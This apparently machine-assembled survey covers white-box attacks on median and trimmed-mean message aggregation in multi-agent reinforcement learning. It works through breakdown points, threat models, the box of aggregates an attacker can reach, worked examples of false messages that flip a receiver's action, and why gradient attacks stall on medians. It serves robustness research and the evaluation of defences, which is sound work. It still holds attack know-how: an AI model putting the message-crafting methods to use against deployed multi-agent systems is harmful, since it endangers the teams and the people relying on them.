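# White-box attacks on robust message aggregation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

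## How do agents combine messages, and what does a white-box attacker know?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents, by trial and error, to act in a shared environment. Each agent follows a policy, usually a neural network that turns what the agent observes into an action, and training adjusts the policies so that the team collects more reward. Most agents see only a small part of their surroundings. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) lists this partial observability among the problems that messages between agents help to solve. A drone in a search team cannot see behind the next ridge, but a teammate on the other side can report what is there.

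An attacker who takes over one drone, or its radio link, can send false data to the rest of the team. A designer can limit the damage by combining the incoming messages using a statistic that a few bad values cannot shift far, such as a median or a trimmed mean. A white-box attacker knows both the statistic and the network that takes its result as input, and can compute false messages tailored to both.

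### One step of a communicating team

Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, write a single time step in a form general enough to cover most designs. Agent $i$ adds its new observation to its history $\tau^i$, computes a message $m^i$ from that history, sends it, collects its teammates' messages, and draws an action $a^i$ from its policy $\pi^i$:

$$m^i=\mu^i(\tau^i),\qquad a^i\sim\pi^i\big(\cdot\mid\tau^i,\{m^j\}_{j\neq i}\big).$$

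The environment then moves to its next state and returns a reward. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) gives every agent the same reward, so a bad action by one agent lowers the reward for all of them. The paper also makes explicit a stage between sending and acting, in which a rule called the aggregator merges the outgoing messages into one incoming message per agent. The vector it outputs is the aggregate. The agent whose action depends on the aggregate is the receiver, or the victim when an attacker targets it. The network that selects the receiver's action is the receiver policy.

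There are several ways to merge messages, as Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, describe. Concatenating them loses no information but makes the policy's input grow with the team. CommNet, an early and influential design, averages instead. With $n$ received messages $m_1,\dots,m_n$, each a vector of $d$ numbers, the mean is

$$\bar m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}m_j .$$

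Attention replaces the equal weights with computed ones. In TarMAC, each sender attaches a key to its message, the receiver compares the key with its own query, and a close match gives the message more weight in the sum. Canesse and colleagues call attention the current standard, but the mean is still used. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) compared the two in three StarCraft combat scenarios. Attention did better throughout in one especially hard scenario, while in the other two the mean did about as well once messages could travel through enough intermediate agents.

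The median and the trimmed mean have a longer record in distributed training, where many machines compute updates to one model and a few of them may send arbitrary values. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed both rules in that setting ("Byzantine" is the usual word for a participant that may send anything). Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, define them entry by entry. Write $m_j[k]$ for the $k$-th number in message $j$, and $m_{(1)}[k]\le\dots\le m_{(n)}[k]$ for the same numbers in sorted order. Then

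$$\mathrm{med}[k]=\mathrm{median}\big(m_1[k],\dots,m_n[k]\big),$$

$$\mathrm{trim}_t[k]=\frac{1}{n-2t}\sum_{j=t+1}^{n-t}m_{(j)}[k],\qquad t<\tfrac{n}{2}.$$

One robust way to combine messages is to take their coordinate-wise median. Another is the trimmed mean, which drops the $t$ largest and $t$ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. With $t=0$ it is the plain mean, and with $t$ as large as possible it is the median, so a designer can choose $t$ to get a rule between the two.

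Both rules treat each entry separately, so the aggregate may not resemble any message an agent sent. For example, the coordinate-wise median of $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ is $(0,0,0)$. Distributed training runs for many rounds, and each aggregate changes the model slightly, whereas an agent that receives messages acts on its aggregate at once. A proof that training ends up near a good model therefore does not directly apply to a message layer.

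### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is a standard statistical measure of how much corruption an aggregation rule can tolerate. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces it to Hampel's 1968 dissertation. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019) defines it for a finite sample as the largest share of inputs that can take arbitrary values while the output stays within a finite distance of its original value.

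Suppose five teammates report the distance to an obstacle as 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 metres. The mean and the median are both 2.2. Now suppose the first is a compromised sender, meaning a teammate, or a channel from one, whose messages the attacker controls, and the attacker replaces 2.0 with 1,000. The mean jumps to 201.8, and a larger false value would raise it further, without limit. The median moves to 2.3 and stays there however large the false value gets. A trimmed mean with $t=1$ also gives 2.3. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes the same weakness in an agent that moves according to the average of the GPS coordinates it receives, which an attacker can exploit by learning to send extreme coordinates.

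By Park and colleagues' definition, the mean has a breakdown point of 0, the trimmed mean has one of $t/n$, and the median has one of $\lfloor (n-1)/2\rfloor/n$, which is two senders out of five in the example. Some authors instead report the smallest share that breaks the rule. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* uses this convention and gives $1/n$ for the mean and $(t+1)/n$ for the trimmed mean. The two conventions differ by one sender, which is 20% of a team of five.

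The breakdown point becomes uninformative when messages have a known range. Davies and Gather point out that prior knowledge of the range makes a breakdown point of 1 attainable, and many communicating teams clip their messages, for instance to values between −1 and 1. The mean of clipped messages always stays within that interval, so formally it cannot be broken. Yet one sender in eight can still shift each entry of the mean by as much as 0.25, which may be enough for an attacker. An attacker who controls too few senders to break an aggregate can still move it. The median above moved by 0.1, and Dong and colleagues bound the drift of both robust rules by a multiple of the spread among the honest messages, those that arrive as the trained team intended.

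### The threat model

Xue and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with complete knowledge of the network under attack: its architecture, its parameters and any defence around it. They set that case aside as too idealistic. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) give the attacker all of this knowledge in *Finding the Weakest Link* to explore the worst case. The objection that this is too idealistic seems weak for teams that share parameters, which is common. Sun and colleagues, for example, trained their agents with one shared policy network. An attacker who captures one agent in such a team probably also has a copy of the receiver's policy.

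Authors use the term "white-box" inconsistently. Sun and colleagues apply it to an attacker who knows the victim's reward, and *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to one who sees the global state and knows which algorithms the agents run. A gradient attack on a median layer would require knowing the aggregator, the receiver policy and its parameters, and an attacker who fits either description may not know all three.

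An attacker's knowledge is one part of a threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. The other parts are a few choices that vary between studies.

- How many senders does the attacker control? Sun and colleagues allow $C<(N-1)/2$ in a team of $N$ agents, since each extra channel costs the attacker effort and raises the risk of detection. With nine agents that means three of the eight messages reaching the victim, exactly the number a median of eight can tolerate. Xue and colleagues allow several malicious agents but assume that they do not coordinate.
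- Is there a limit on how much a message may change? Standen and colleagues cap the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered message, and Xue and colleagues penalize the squared distance while training their attacker. Both want the attack to be hard to notice. Sun and colleagues set no cap, arguing that swapping one word in a sentence can be a large numerical change and still look ordinary. Against a median, the cap may matter less than it first appears, because a value far beyond the honest ones achieves no more than a value just beyond them.
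- Does the attacker see the honest messages before sending? These fix where the median can land, so an attacker who sees them can calculate the aggregate exactly, and one who does not has to guess. Standen and colleagues' attacker intercepts the traffic. In Xue and colleagues' model a malicious agent sees the merged message it has received and the message it was about to send. The learned attacker of Sun and colleagues works only from its own observation.
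- Does it target one receiver or everyone? Standen and colleagues separate single-victim attacks, which alter what one agent receives, from broadcast attacks, which alter messages on their way to the whole team. A broadcast attacker has to find one false message that works on many receivers with different observations. A single-victim attacker can tailor it.
- Does the attack happen during training or after deployment? An attacker present during training can corrupt what the agents learn. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) gives a small example in which three honest agents estimate their team's average reward by exchanging model parameters and trimming the largest and smallest values. One Byzantine agent sends the same constant parameters every time. The honest agents' estimate in one state ends up above the highest reward that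 any of them actually receives there.

The main case below is an attack after deployment, when training has finished, the agents' policies are fixed, and the attacker controls some of the messages that a receiver gets at each step. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls attacks at this stage a widely adopted setting, although its own attacker alters sensor readings rather than messages.

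### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is the same whatever the defence. Sun and colleagues used several fixed attacks. In one task, the attacker fills its message with randomly chosen values of 1 and −1. In another, where messages report customers' demand for products, it shuffles the true figures or swaps the highest with the lowest. An adaptive attack is tailored to the particular defence. Sun and colleagues trained an adaptive attacker by reinforcement learning, with the victim's loss as its reward, against receivers that included their own defence, which takes a vote over many small subsets of the messages.

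Knowing the aggregation rule helps an attacker a good deal when that rule is a median. If two compromised senders each set a message entry to 1 or −1 at random, and the honest values lie in between, then half the time the two cancel and the median is the same as for the honest messages alone. An attacker who knows that the agents take a median sets both entries to the same value every time, choosing whichever does more harm. Random attacks are therefore a fairly easy test of a defence. Xue and colleagues similarly expect their own message filter to lose effectiveness rapidly once attackers know of it and adjust.

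Adaptive and white-box are separate properties. An attacker can learn by trial and error against a defended team without seeing its parameters, which makes the attack adaptive but not white-box. An attack is white-box but not adaptive when the attacker has full access to the receiver policy but ignores the median when computing a perturbation.

### From a shifted aggregate to a worse result

The attacker moves the aggregate to change what the receiver does. Suppose the receiver in the earlier example brakes when the reported distance falls below 2.25 metres. Shifting the median from 2.2 to 2.3 then prevents it from braking. If the threshold were 3 metres, the receiver would brake despite the shift, because both values are below 3.

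A changed action may do no harm, because another action can lead to much the same outcome. Standen and colleagues call the change of action attack success and the loss of team performance attack impact, and they show that an attack can have high success but little impact. In a traffic task with up to 20 cars, they compared attacks made at roughly a quarter of the time steps. One changed the victim's action every time, but the team's reward fell only from −28.2 to −29.1. Another changed the action 99% of the time and reduced the reward to −169.8, with more than 13 collisions, compared with almost none for the unattacked team.

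### The test environments

Most of the experiments use a few small simulated tasks. Researchers freely adjust the rules, so scores from two studies are often not comparable even when the task has the same name.

- FoodCollector, from Sun and colleagues, puts nine agents on a plane, each looking for food of its own colour. A teammate who spots the food sends its location in a message of eight numbers between −1 and 1, and the receiver policy reads all the messages concatenated. Agents affect one another only through messages, which makes the task convenient for studying attacks on them.
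- Predator-Prey has a team of predators with limited sight hunting prey. Standen and colleagues use three predators and six prey that move at random; Canesse and colleagues use a single prey that stays still.
- Traffic Junction sends cars along set routes through one or more crossings, and each car can only brake or go. In *AC2C* (2023), a study of messages relayed over two hops, the cars cannot see one another at all and depend entirely on communication.
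- Cooperative Navigation asks agents to reach landmarks without colliding. *AC2C* uses ten of each.
- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge takes combat scenarios from the game StarCraft II and, as *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) sets out, gives each unit its own agent with a limited field of view. *SMACv2* (2022) counts 14 scenarios and notes that units have no explicit means of communication at test time, so researchers who study messages have to add a channel themselves.

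## How far can an attacker move a median or trimmed mean, and when does that change the action?

An attacker who controls a minority of the senders can set each entry of a median to any value between two particular honest values, but none outside them. A trimmed mean that drops enough values limits the attacker to a similar interval, and both results follow from counting ranks.

### The interval for a median

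Take one entry of the messages. There are $n$ senders, with $n$ odd, and $b$ of them are compromised, fewer than half. Sort the $n-b$ honest values as $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(n-b)}$ and let $k=(n+1)/2$, so that the median is the $k$-th smallest of all $n$ values. Whatever the compromised senders send,

$$x_{(k-b)}\le \mathrm{med}\le x_{(k)}.$$

At most $b$ of the $k$ smallest values received are false, so at least $k-b$ are honest. The median is at least as large as each of these, so it is at least $x_{(k-b)}$. For the upper bound, the honest values $x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(k)}$ are $k$ values no larger than $x_{(k)}$, so the median, which is the $k$-th smallest value received, cannot exceed $x_{(k)}$.

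The attacker can also make the median equal any $v$ inside the interval by having all $b$ compromised senders send $v$. The $b$ false values and the $k-b$ smallest honest values are then at most $v$, for a total of $k$ values. At most $k-1$ values are strictly below $v$, because $x_{(k)}$ and all later honest values are at least $v$. The $k$-th smallest value is therefore $v$.

An attacker needs less precision to reach an end of the interval. Any $b$ values below all the honest ones move the median to $x_{(k-b)}$, and any $b$ values above them move it to $x_{(k)}$. In the earlier example of five distance reports, $k=3$ and $b=1$, so the interval runs from 2.2 to 2.3 metres.

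Jia, Fang and Gong (2023), in *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning*, derive such intervals for a setting where participants such as banks or hospitals train models on private data and exchange the models directly with one another. They also cover an even number of senders, where the median is the average of the two middle values and may differ from the target even if the attacker sends the target value. If the honest values are 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7 and there is one compromised sender, the median can lie anywhere from 1.5 to 4. To make the median 3, the attacker has to send 4, which gives $(2+4)/2=3$, because sending 3 gives only 2.5.

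The rank count applies to each entry separately, so the false values can come from different senders in different entries. *Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) studies this more general case, in which faulty hardware or a noisy channel may corrupt a different message in each entry. Every message can then contain a false number while each entry still has an honest majority.

### The interval for a trimmed mean

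The same counting argument bounds more than the middle value. The value of overall rank $r$ lies between $x_{(r-b)}$ and $x_{(r)}$ for every $r$ from $b+1$ to $n-b$. A trimmed mean averages the values of ranks $t+1$ to $n-t$. If $t\ge b$, all of those ranks fall in the range where the bound applies, and averaging the bounds gives

$$\frac{1}{n-2t}\sum_{r=t+1}^{n-t}x_{(r-b)}\;\le\;\mathrm{trim}_t\;\le\;\frac{1}{n-2t}\sum_{r=t+1}^{n-t}x_{(r)}.$$

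The attacker reaches the lower end by sending $b$ values below all the honest ones and the upper end by sending $b$ values above them. To reach a point in between, the attacker has all compromised senders send the same number $v$. As $v$ increases from one extreme to the other, the trimmed mean changes continuously and never decreases, so a few rounds of bisection find the right $v$. With $t=(n-1)/2$, only the middle rank remains, and the formula reduces to the interval for the median.

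Jia and colleagues give an explicit recipe for the case $t=b$. Some compromised senders send values extreme enough for the rule to discard, which pushes honest values out at the other end, and the remaining compromised senders share a value that brings the average to the target. The attack aimed to make the victims' models less accurate but still useful enough to learn from. Exact placement mattered because the best aggregate for this aim was often inside the interval, not at the largest possible shift. On CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, with 30% of the participants attacking, the attackers' own final models were at least 11% more accurate than the victims'.

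The limit disappears when $t<b$. If all compromised senders send a large value $V$, the rule drops only $t$ of those values, and the other $b-t$ enter the average:

$$\mathrm{trim}_t=\frac{1}{n-2t}\Big(\sum_{r=t+1}^{n-b}x_{(r)}+(b-t)V\Big).$$

If the honest values are 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7 and two compromised senders both send $V \ge 7$, trimming one value from each end ($t=1$) leaves a mean of $(16+V)/5$. Sending $V=484$ makes the trimmed mean 100. A designer therefore needs a reliable upper limit on the number of compromised senders. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, found that trimming more values weakened their attack but slightly increased the error when there was no attack, which gives a designer a reason to set $t$ too low.

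Published guarantees are often looser than these intervals. A lemma in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) shows that, with enough trimming, any surviving false value lies between the smallest and largest honest values, so the guarantee needs no limit on message size. For the same five honest values and $t=2$, a surviving false value could lie anywhere from 0 to 7, while the trimmed mean can only range from 1 to 5.

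### From intervals to a box

A compromised sender chooses every entry of its message freely, so the attacker can pick a point in each entry's interval independently. With $d$ entries and intervals $[\ell_j,u_j]$, the reachable set is the box

$$B=[\ell_1,u_1]\times\dots\times[\ell_d,u_d].$$

The attacker searches this box for an aggregate that makes the receiver policy choose another action, then uses the placement rules above to construct messages that produce it. The search is over $d$ numbers, regardless of how many senders the attacker controls, and it avoids the zero gradients that a median has with respect to most of its inputs. If no aggregate in the box changes the action, no set of false messages can change it at that step. The receiver cannot run this check directly because it does not know which messages are honest, so certificates must work without that information.

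The box describes the attacker's options exactly under three assumptions.

- The attacker sees the honest messages before sending its own. Without them it can still reach the ends of the intervals by sending extreme values, but it cannot aim at a point inside. Where extreme values might attract attention, it can estimate how far the honest ones extend, as Fang and colleagues did from the compromised devices' own data. They sent values three to four standard deviations from the mean, which with 100 devices, 20 of them compromised, would exceed every honest value with a probability of roughly 0.90 to 0.998 if the values follow a normal distribution.
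- There is one receiver, or the attacker can send each receiver a different message, as Jia and colleagues' attackers do. For a broadcast attacker, points that would fool only one receiver may be of no use.
- Messages reach the policy only through the aggregator. If the policy also reads individual messages, the attacker has more ways to influence it than the box contains. The same is true if teammates answer a false message with new messages of their own in a second round of communication, because the honest values then move as well.

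### When the action changes

For a linear policy with two actions, no search is necessary. Let the receiver take the first action when the margin $g(z)=w\cdot z+c$ is positive and the second otherwise. Here $z$ is the aggregate, $w$ holds one weight per entry, and $c$ collects everything that does not depend on messages, such as the receiver's own observation. Let $z^\circ$ be the aggregate of the honest messages alone, with $g(z^\circ)>0$. The attacker wants the margin as low as possible. Lowering entry $j$ helps if $w_j$ is positive, and raising it helps if $w_j$ is negative, so each interval has one harmful end. The largest possible loss of margin is

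$$L=\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|\,\delta_j,\qquad \delta_j=\begin{cases}z^\circ_j-\ell_j & \text{if } w_j>0,\\ u_j-z^\circ_j & \text{if } w_j<0.\end{cases}$$

The attack succeeds exactly when $L\ge g(z^\circ)$. The worst corner of the box depends only on the signs of the weights. An attacker who knows a linear policy can therefore reduce the margin as much as possible without seeing any honest message, by sending extreme values with the right signs, but it will not know in advance whether the action flips.

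With more than two actions, the attacker repeats the calculation for each alternative, comparing its score with the current action's. A neural network is harder to attack this way because the effect of an entry may change sign from one part of the box to another. The most harmful aggregate may then lie inside the box, so checking corners is not enough. Checking every corner is also slow when messages are long, since there are 256 corners for FoodCollector's eight-number messages and about $1.8\times10^{19}$ for messages of 64 numbers.

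### A two-number example

Suppose a receiver gets seven messages, each containing two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Two of the senders are compromised. The honest values are 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7 for $x$ and 0, 0.5, 1, 1.6 and 2 for $y$. The receiver keeps going if $0.1x+2y-1.5$ is positive and stops otherwise.

The honest median is $(2,1)$, with a margin of $0.2+2-1.5=0.7$, so the receiver keeps going. With $n=7$, $k=4$ and $b=2$, each entry of the attacked median can lie anywhere between the second and the fourth honest value, which gives the box $[1,6]\times[0.5,1.6]$.

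An attacker who wants to move the median as far as possible sends large values, which move it to $(6,1.6)$. The margin rises to 2.3, so the receiver keeps going. An attacker who knows the policy sends small values instead, which move the median to $(1,0.5)$. This shift is about a quarter as long, but the margin falls to $-0.4$ and the receiver stops. The formula gives the same answer, since $L=0.1\times1+2\times0.5=1.1$ exceeds the original margin of 0.7.

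Nearly all of that loss comes from $y$. Moving $x$ alone to its harmful end leaves a margin of 0.6, while any $y$ below 0.65 stops the receiver even if $x$ stays at 2. The attacker can therefore stop the receiver with $(2,0.6)$, a shift of only 0.4.

A trimmed mean with $t=2$ averages ranks three to five. The attacker can move the first coordinate between $(0+1+2)/3=1$ and $(2+6+7)/3=5$, and the second between $(0+0.5+1)/3=0.5$ and $(1+1.6+2)/3\approx1.53$. The lower corner is again $(1,0.5)$, so the attack that defeats the median also defeats the trimmed mean.

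| Aggregate | Rule that can produce it | Distance from (2, 1) | Margin | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | both, honest messages only | 0 | 0.7 | keep going |
| (6, 1.6) | median | 4.04 | 2.3 | keep going |
| (5, 1.53) | both | 3.05 | 2.07 | keep going |
| (1, 0.5) | both | 1.12 | −0.4 | stop |
| (2, 0.6) | both | 0.40 | −0.1 | stop |

### Aggregates that no teammate sent

The example lists $x$ and $y$ separately, and a corner of the box can combine values that never occur together. Suppose the five honest messages are $(0,2)$, $(1,1.6)$, $(2,1)$, $(6,0.5)$ and $(7,0)$, so that a large $x$ always comes with a small $y$. No teammate sent anything close to the corner $(1,0.5)$. This corner is also outside the convex hull of the honest messages (the set of all their weighted averages), because any point in the hull with $x=1$ has a $y$ of at least 1.5.

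To produce the corner, both false messages must have an $x$ of at most 1 and a $y$ of at most 0.5. A defender could look for this combination, which stands out next to the honest messages, but a median that treats every entry separately ignores it. An attacker who could only repeat honest messages would fail here. Two copies of $(7,0)$, for example, move the median to $(6,0.5)$ and leave a margin of 0.1, and no other pair of copies leaves a smaller margin.

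Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, give an example where the aggregate is not a valid message. Three honest participants each send a probability vector with one entry of 2/3 and two of 1/6, and the 2/3 is in a different position for each participant. Agreeing on each entry separately can produce $(1/6,1/6,1/6)$, whose entries add up to 1/2 instead of 1. A policy trained on probability vectors may never have seen such an input.

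They also work out how many messages a rule needs to guarantee a result inside the honest hull. If $f$ messages are false and each message contains $d$ numbers, the receiver needs at least $(d+1)f+1$ messages in total. With one compromised sender and eight-number messages, that is ten, but the victim in FoodCollector receives eight. This condition is hard for small teams to meet, and a result inside the hull doesn't guarantee the right action. In the example above, the hull contains $(7,0)$, an honest message that would make the receiver stop if it were the aggregate.

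### Attacks that only shift the aggregate

Most published attacks on medians and trimmed means come from federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. These attacks show how far false values can push the two rules during training, so they are only indirect evidence about a deployed receiver.

The attack by Fang and colleagues became a standard test. In its full-knowledge version, the attacker sees every honest model and knows the aggregation rule. It works out whether each parameter of the shared model would go up or down in the current round, and pushes it the other way as far as possible. Let $s_j$ be 1 if parameter $j$ would rise and $-1$ if it would fall. The attack maximizes

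$$s^{\top}(w-w'),$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are here the shared model without and with the attack. Against a trimmed mean, the solution is to send values below all the honest ones when $s_j=1$ and above them when $s_j=-1$. Fang and colleagues use the same values against the median. In terms of the box, $s$ selects a corner, just as the signs of the policy's weights do in the linear example. To avoid obvious outliers, the false values stay within a factor of two of the most extreme honest value.

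With 20 of 100 devices compromised, the attack raised a neural network's error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 6% to 23% under the trimmed mean and from 6% to 32% under the median. Random values drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the devices' models left the error at 7% under the trimmed mean and 6% under the median. Xie and colleagues saw a similar gap with 6 of 20 workers compromised. Random vectors with a very large spread slowed training only slightly under a trimmed mean, but training settled on bad solutions when all six false vectors pointed opposite to the sum of the honest vectors.

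Fang and colleagues also tried maximizing the size of the shift regardless of its direction. Against the median and trimmed mean, this did substantially worse than opposing the honest direction, so even in training, the largest shift is not necessarily the most harmful. *XFED* (2026) describes a newer attack, PoisonedFL, which keeps its false updates consistent across rounds because attacks planned separately for each round partly cancel out over time.

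Some current work still measures an attack by distance alone. In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows the aggregation rule and all the local updates, and maximizes the distance between the aggregates with and without the attack. This is a reasonable test of how far an attacker can move the aggregate. In the two-number example, however, the attacker would choose $(6,1.6)$, and the measured effect would be large even though the receiver never changes its action.

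### How the spread of honest values helps the attacker

The width of each interval depends on how much the honest values differ. If they are all equal, the interval is a single point and a minority of attackers cannot move the aggregate. Fang and colleagues found that the error under attack rose as the devices' training data became less alike, although it also rose without an attack. Teammates who observe different parts of an environment have good reason to send different messages, so an attacker may be able to move the aggregate far even when every honest message is accurate.

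*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) proposes reducing the spread artificially. The server forms two extreme vectors, one from the largest value in each entry and one from the smallest. It then finds the received update farthest from both and adds several copies of it before taking the median or trimmed mean. In the two-number example, two extra copies of the honest message $(2,1)$ would shrink both median intervals to a single point and stop the attack.

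An attacker who knows the selection rule can try to get its own message copied. If both compromised senders send $(3.5,0)$, that message is farther from the two extremes than any honest message, however the honest values pair up. With two copies added, four of the nine messages are $(3.5,0)$ and the median becomes $(3.5,0)$. The margin is then $-1.15$, lower than the attacker could make it without the defence. This is a constructed case with two numbers per message, and the defence did well against the twelve attacks in its own evaluation on much larger models. Even so, a test of such a defence has to include an attacker who knows how the server picks the copies.

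### Parameter sharing between learning agents

In *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation* (2022), Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues apply a white-box attack to reinforcement learning agents that share network weights while they train. The agents learn the same task in separate environments, and each one combines its weights with those of its neighbours. The attacker controls what one agent shares and wants to harm a particular neighbour. It trains a virtual agent to follow a bad policy, then tries to pull the target's weights towards the virtual agent's.

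When the target takes a plain average, the attacker can solve for the message that moves it by exactly the step the attacker wants. To move a coordinate-wise median, the attacker has to shorten the step until its false value is itself the median. In the experiments, the target combined its own weights with those of two neighbours, one of them compromised, so the attacker could move the median anywhere between the two honest values but not outside them. The paper reports that the attack was less effective against the median than against the average.

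This attack aims for a specific point, which makes it closer to an attack on a policy than one that only maximizes distance. But that point is still a set of network weights, and the harm appears only after the target has learned from them over many updates.

The paper's own defence uses the medoid, which is the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others, or a smooth version that averages the vectors with unequal weights. The medoid never produces a combination that nobody sent, but it can select a false vector. It always lies within the convex hull of the received vectors, but that hull includes the false ones.

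### Choosing when to interfere

A deployed receiver makes many decisions, some with much smaller margins than others. An attacker who can compute the box could interfere only when it contains a harmful action and send ordinary messages the rest of the time.

Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, test how much timing helps an attacker in federated reinforcement learning, where agents train a shared policy by sending updates to a server. Their attacker does not know the aggregation rule or see the other agents' updates. It finds states where the current policy is almost undecided between actions, as measured by entropy, and uses only those states to build an update that favours an action fixed in advance. It then scales the update to match an honest one and clips it to a range based on its own past honest updates.

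In a first test on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the server used FedPG-BR, a filter designed for federated reinforcement learning. Interfering in every state reduced the final return by 36.65. Interfering in a random 5.7% of states reduced it by 91.99, and interfering in about the same number of states chosen by entropy reduced it by 148.17. Over three variants of the task, the average reduction was 218.75 with entropy and 115.92 with random choice, though random choice reduced the return more in one variant.

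High entropy is linked fairly directly to a small margin, because an undecided policy gives its leading actions similar scores and a small change can reorder them. Zheng and Chen found that the median effect of small perturbations on the policy's behaviour was 6.6 times as large in the states that entropy selected as in the others. A white-box attacker on a message layer could compare the margin with the worst-case loss, so it would not need entropy as a substitute.

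Results against robust aggregators vary widely. With 10 of 30 agents compromised, all sending to one server, the attack lowered the return on LunarLander by 434.35 under the median and 193.38 under the trimmed mean. Under a plain average, the attacked runs ended with a return 57.19 higher than the clean ones. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the return fell by 42.80 under the median and 5.87 under the trimmed mean. Each configuration had three runs, which is few for results this uneven, so the ranking of the aggregators is tentative. The effect of timing is better supported, because the false updates were constructed the same way throughout that comparison.

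### Messages inside the accepted range

Trimming removes extreme values but cannot detect false values within the accepted range. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) points out that when agents exchange parameters while they learn, false messages within that range still cause a systematic bias. Existing trimmed-mean methods therefore guarantee only that the agents end up near the result they would have reached without an attack, and it is generally hard to say how near.

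In the two-number example, the attacker can raise the median of $x$ by 4 but lower it by only 1, because the honest values above the middle are more spread out than those below. An attacker who pushes the median in the same direction at every step produces a steady bias that averaging over time does not remove.

Lee and Panagou's remedy uses repeated copies instead of trimming. Every agent forwards the messages it receives, so a message can reach an agent directly and through several shared neighbours. Suppose the attacker can corrupt at most $F$ transmissions per step in the whole network. For pairs of agents with at least $r>2F$ such routes between them, the receiver accepts a message only if at least $r-F$ identical copies arrive. At least $r-F$ correct copies get through, while the attacker can forge at most $F$, fewer than the $r-F$ required. If the network meets a further condition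 and the models of value and reward are linear, the agents converge to the same limit as they would without an attack.

The guarantee covers attacks on the links between agents and assumes the agents themselves are honest. A compromised teammate can send the same false message along every route, so all the copies will match.

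## How can an attacker get a gradient through a median or trimmed mean?

The usual white-box method for finding a harmful input is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how a small change to each number in the input would affect the receiver's decision, takes a small step in the harmful direction, moves back into the allowed range if the step left it, and repeats. PGD often fails on messages that pass through a median or a trimmed mean, because a small change to a false message usually has no effect on the aggregate.

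### Which senders get a gradient

Take one entry of the messages, let $v_j$ be the value from sender $j$, and suppose that no two values are equal. With an odd number of senders, the median is one of the values, so

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{med}}{\partial v_j}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v_j \text{ is the median},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

With an even number, the two middle values get 1/2 each. For the trimmed mean,

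$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{trim}_t}{\partial v_j}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{n-2t} & \text{if } v_j \text{ has a rank from } t+1 \text{ to } n-t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

The derivative of a plain mean with respect to each sender's value is $1/n$. When values tie, a median or trimmed mean may have no derivative, and software either assigns the gradient to one of the tied senders, possibly an honest one, or splits it among them.

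The attacker wants to lower the receiver's margin $g$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $g$ with respect to a false value is the derivative of $g$ with respect to the aggregate, multiplied by the derivative of the aggregate with respect to the false value. If the second factor is zero, the gradient is zero, however sensitive the policy is to the aggregate.

In the two-number example from the previous section, the honest values are 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7 for $x$ and 0, 0.5, 1, 1.6 and 2 for $y$, two of the seven senders are compromised, and the receiver keeps going while $0.1x+2y-1.5$ is positive. The compromised senders could stop the receiver by sending very low values, but PGD doesn't find those values if both senders start at $(10,10)$. The median is then $(6,1.6)$ and the margin is 2.3. Both median values come from honest senders, so the false messages get zero gradient and PGD never moves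 them. A trimmed mean with $t=2$ has the same problem. It drops the two smallest and two largest values in each entry, and the two largest are the false ones. Each of the three remaining values gets a gradient of 1/3, and the false values get zero.

The table shows how the second entry changes when both compromised senders send the same false value $v$. The derivatives are with respect to $v$, so both false values move together.

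| $v$ | Median | Its derivative | Trimmed mean, $t=2$ | Its derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.53 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.47 | 1/3 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.13 | 2/3 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The trimmed mean changes with $v$ across the whole honest range, from 0 to 2, but the median changes only when $v$ is between 0.5 and 1.6. PGD is therefore less likely to stall on the trimmed mean, although the attacker can move the two aggregates by nearly the same amount.

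### Why a stalled attack can look like robustness

If PGD never moves the false messages, the team performs as well at the last step of the attack as at the first. Someone who sees only the final reward may conclude that the median stopped the attack.

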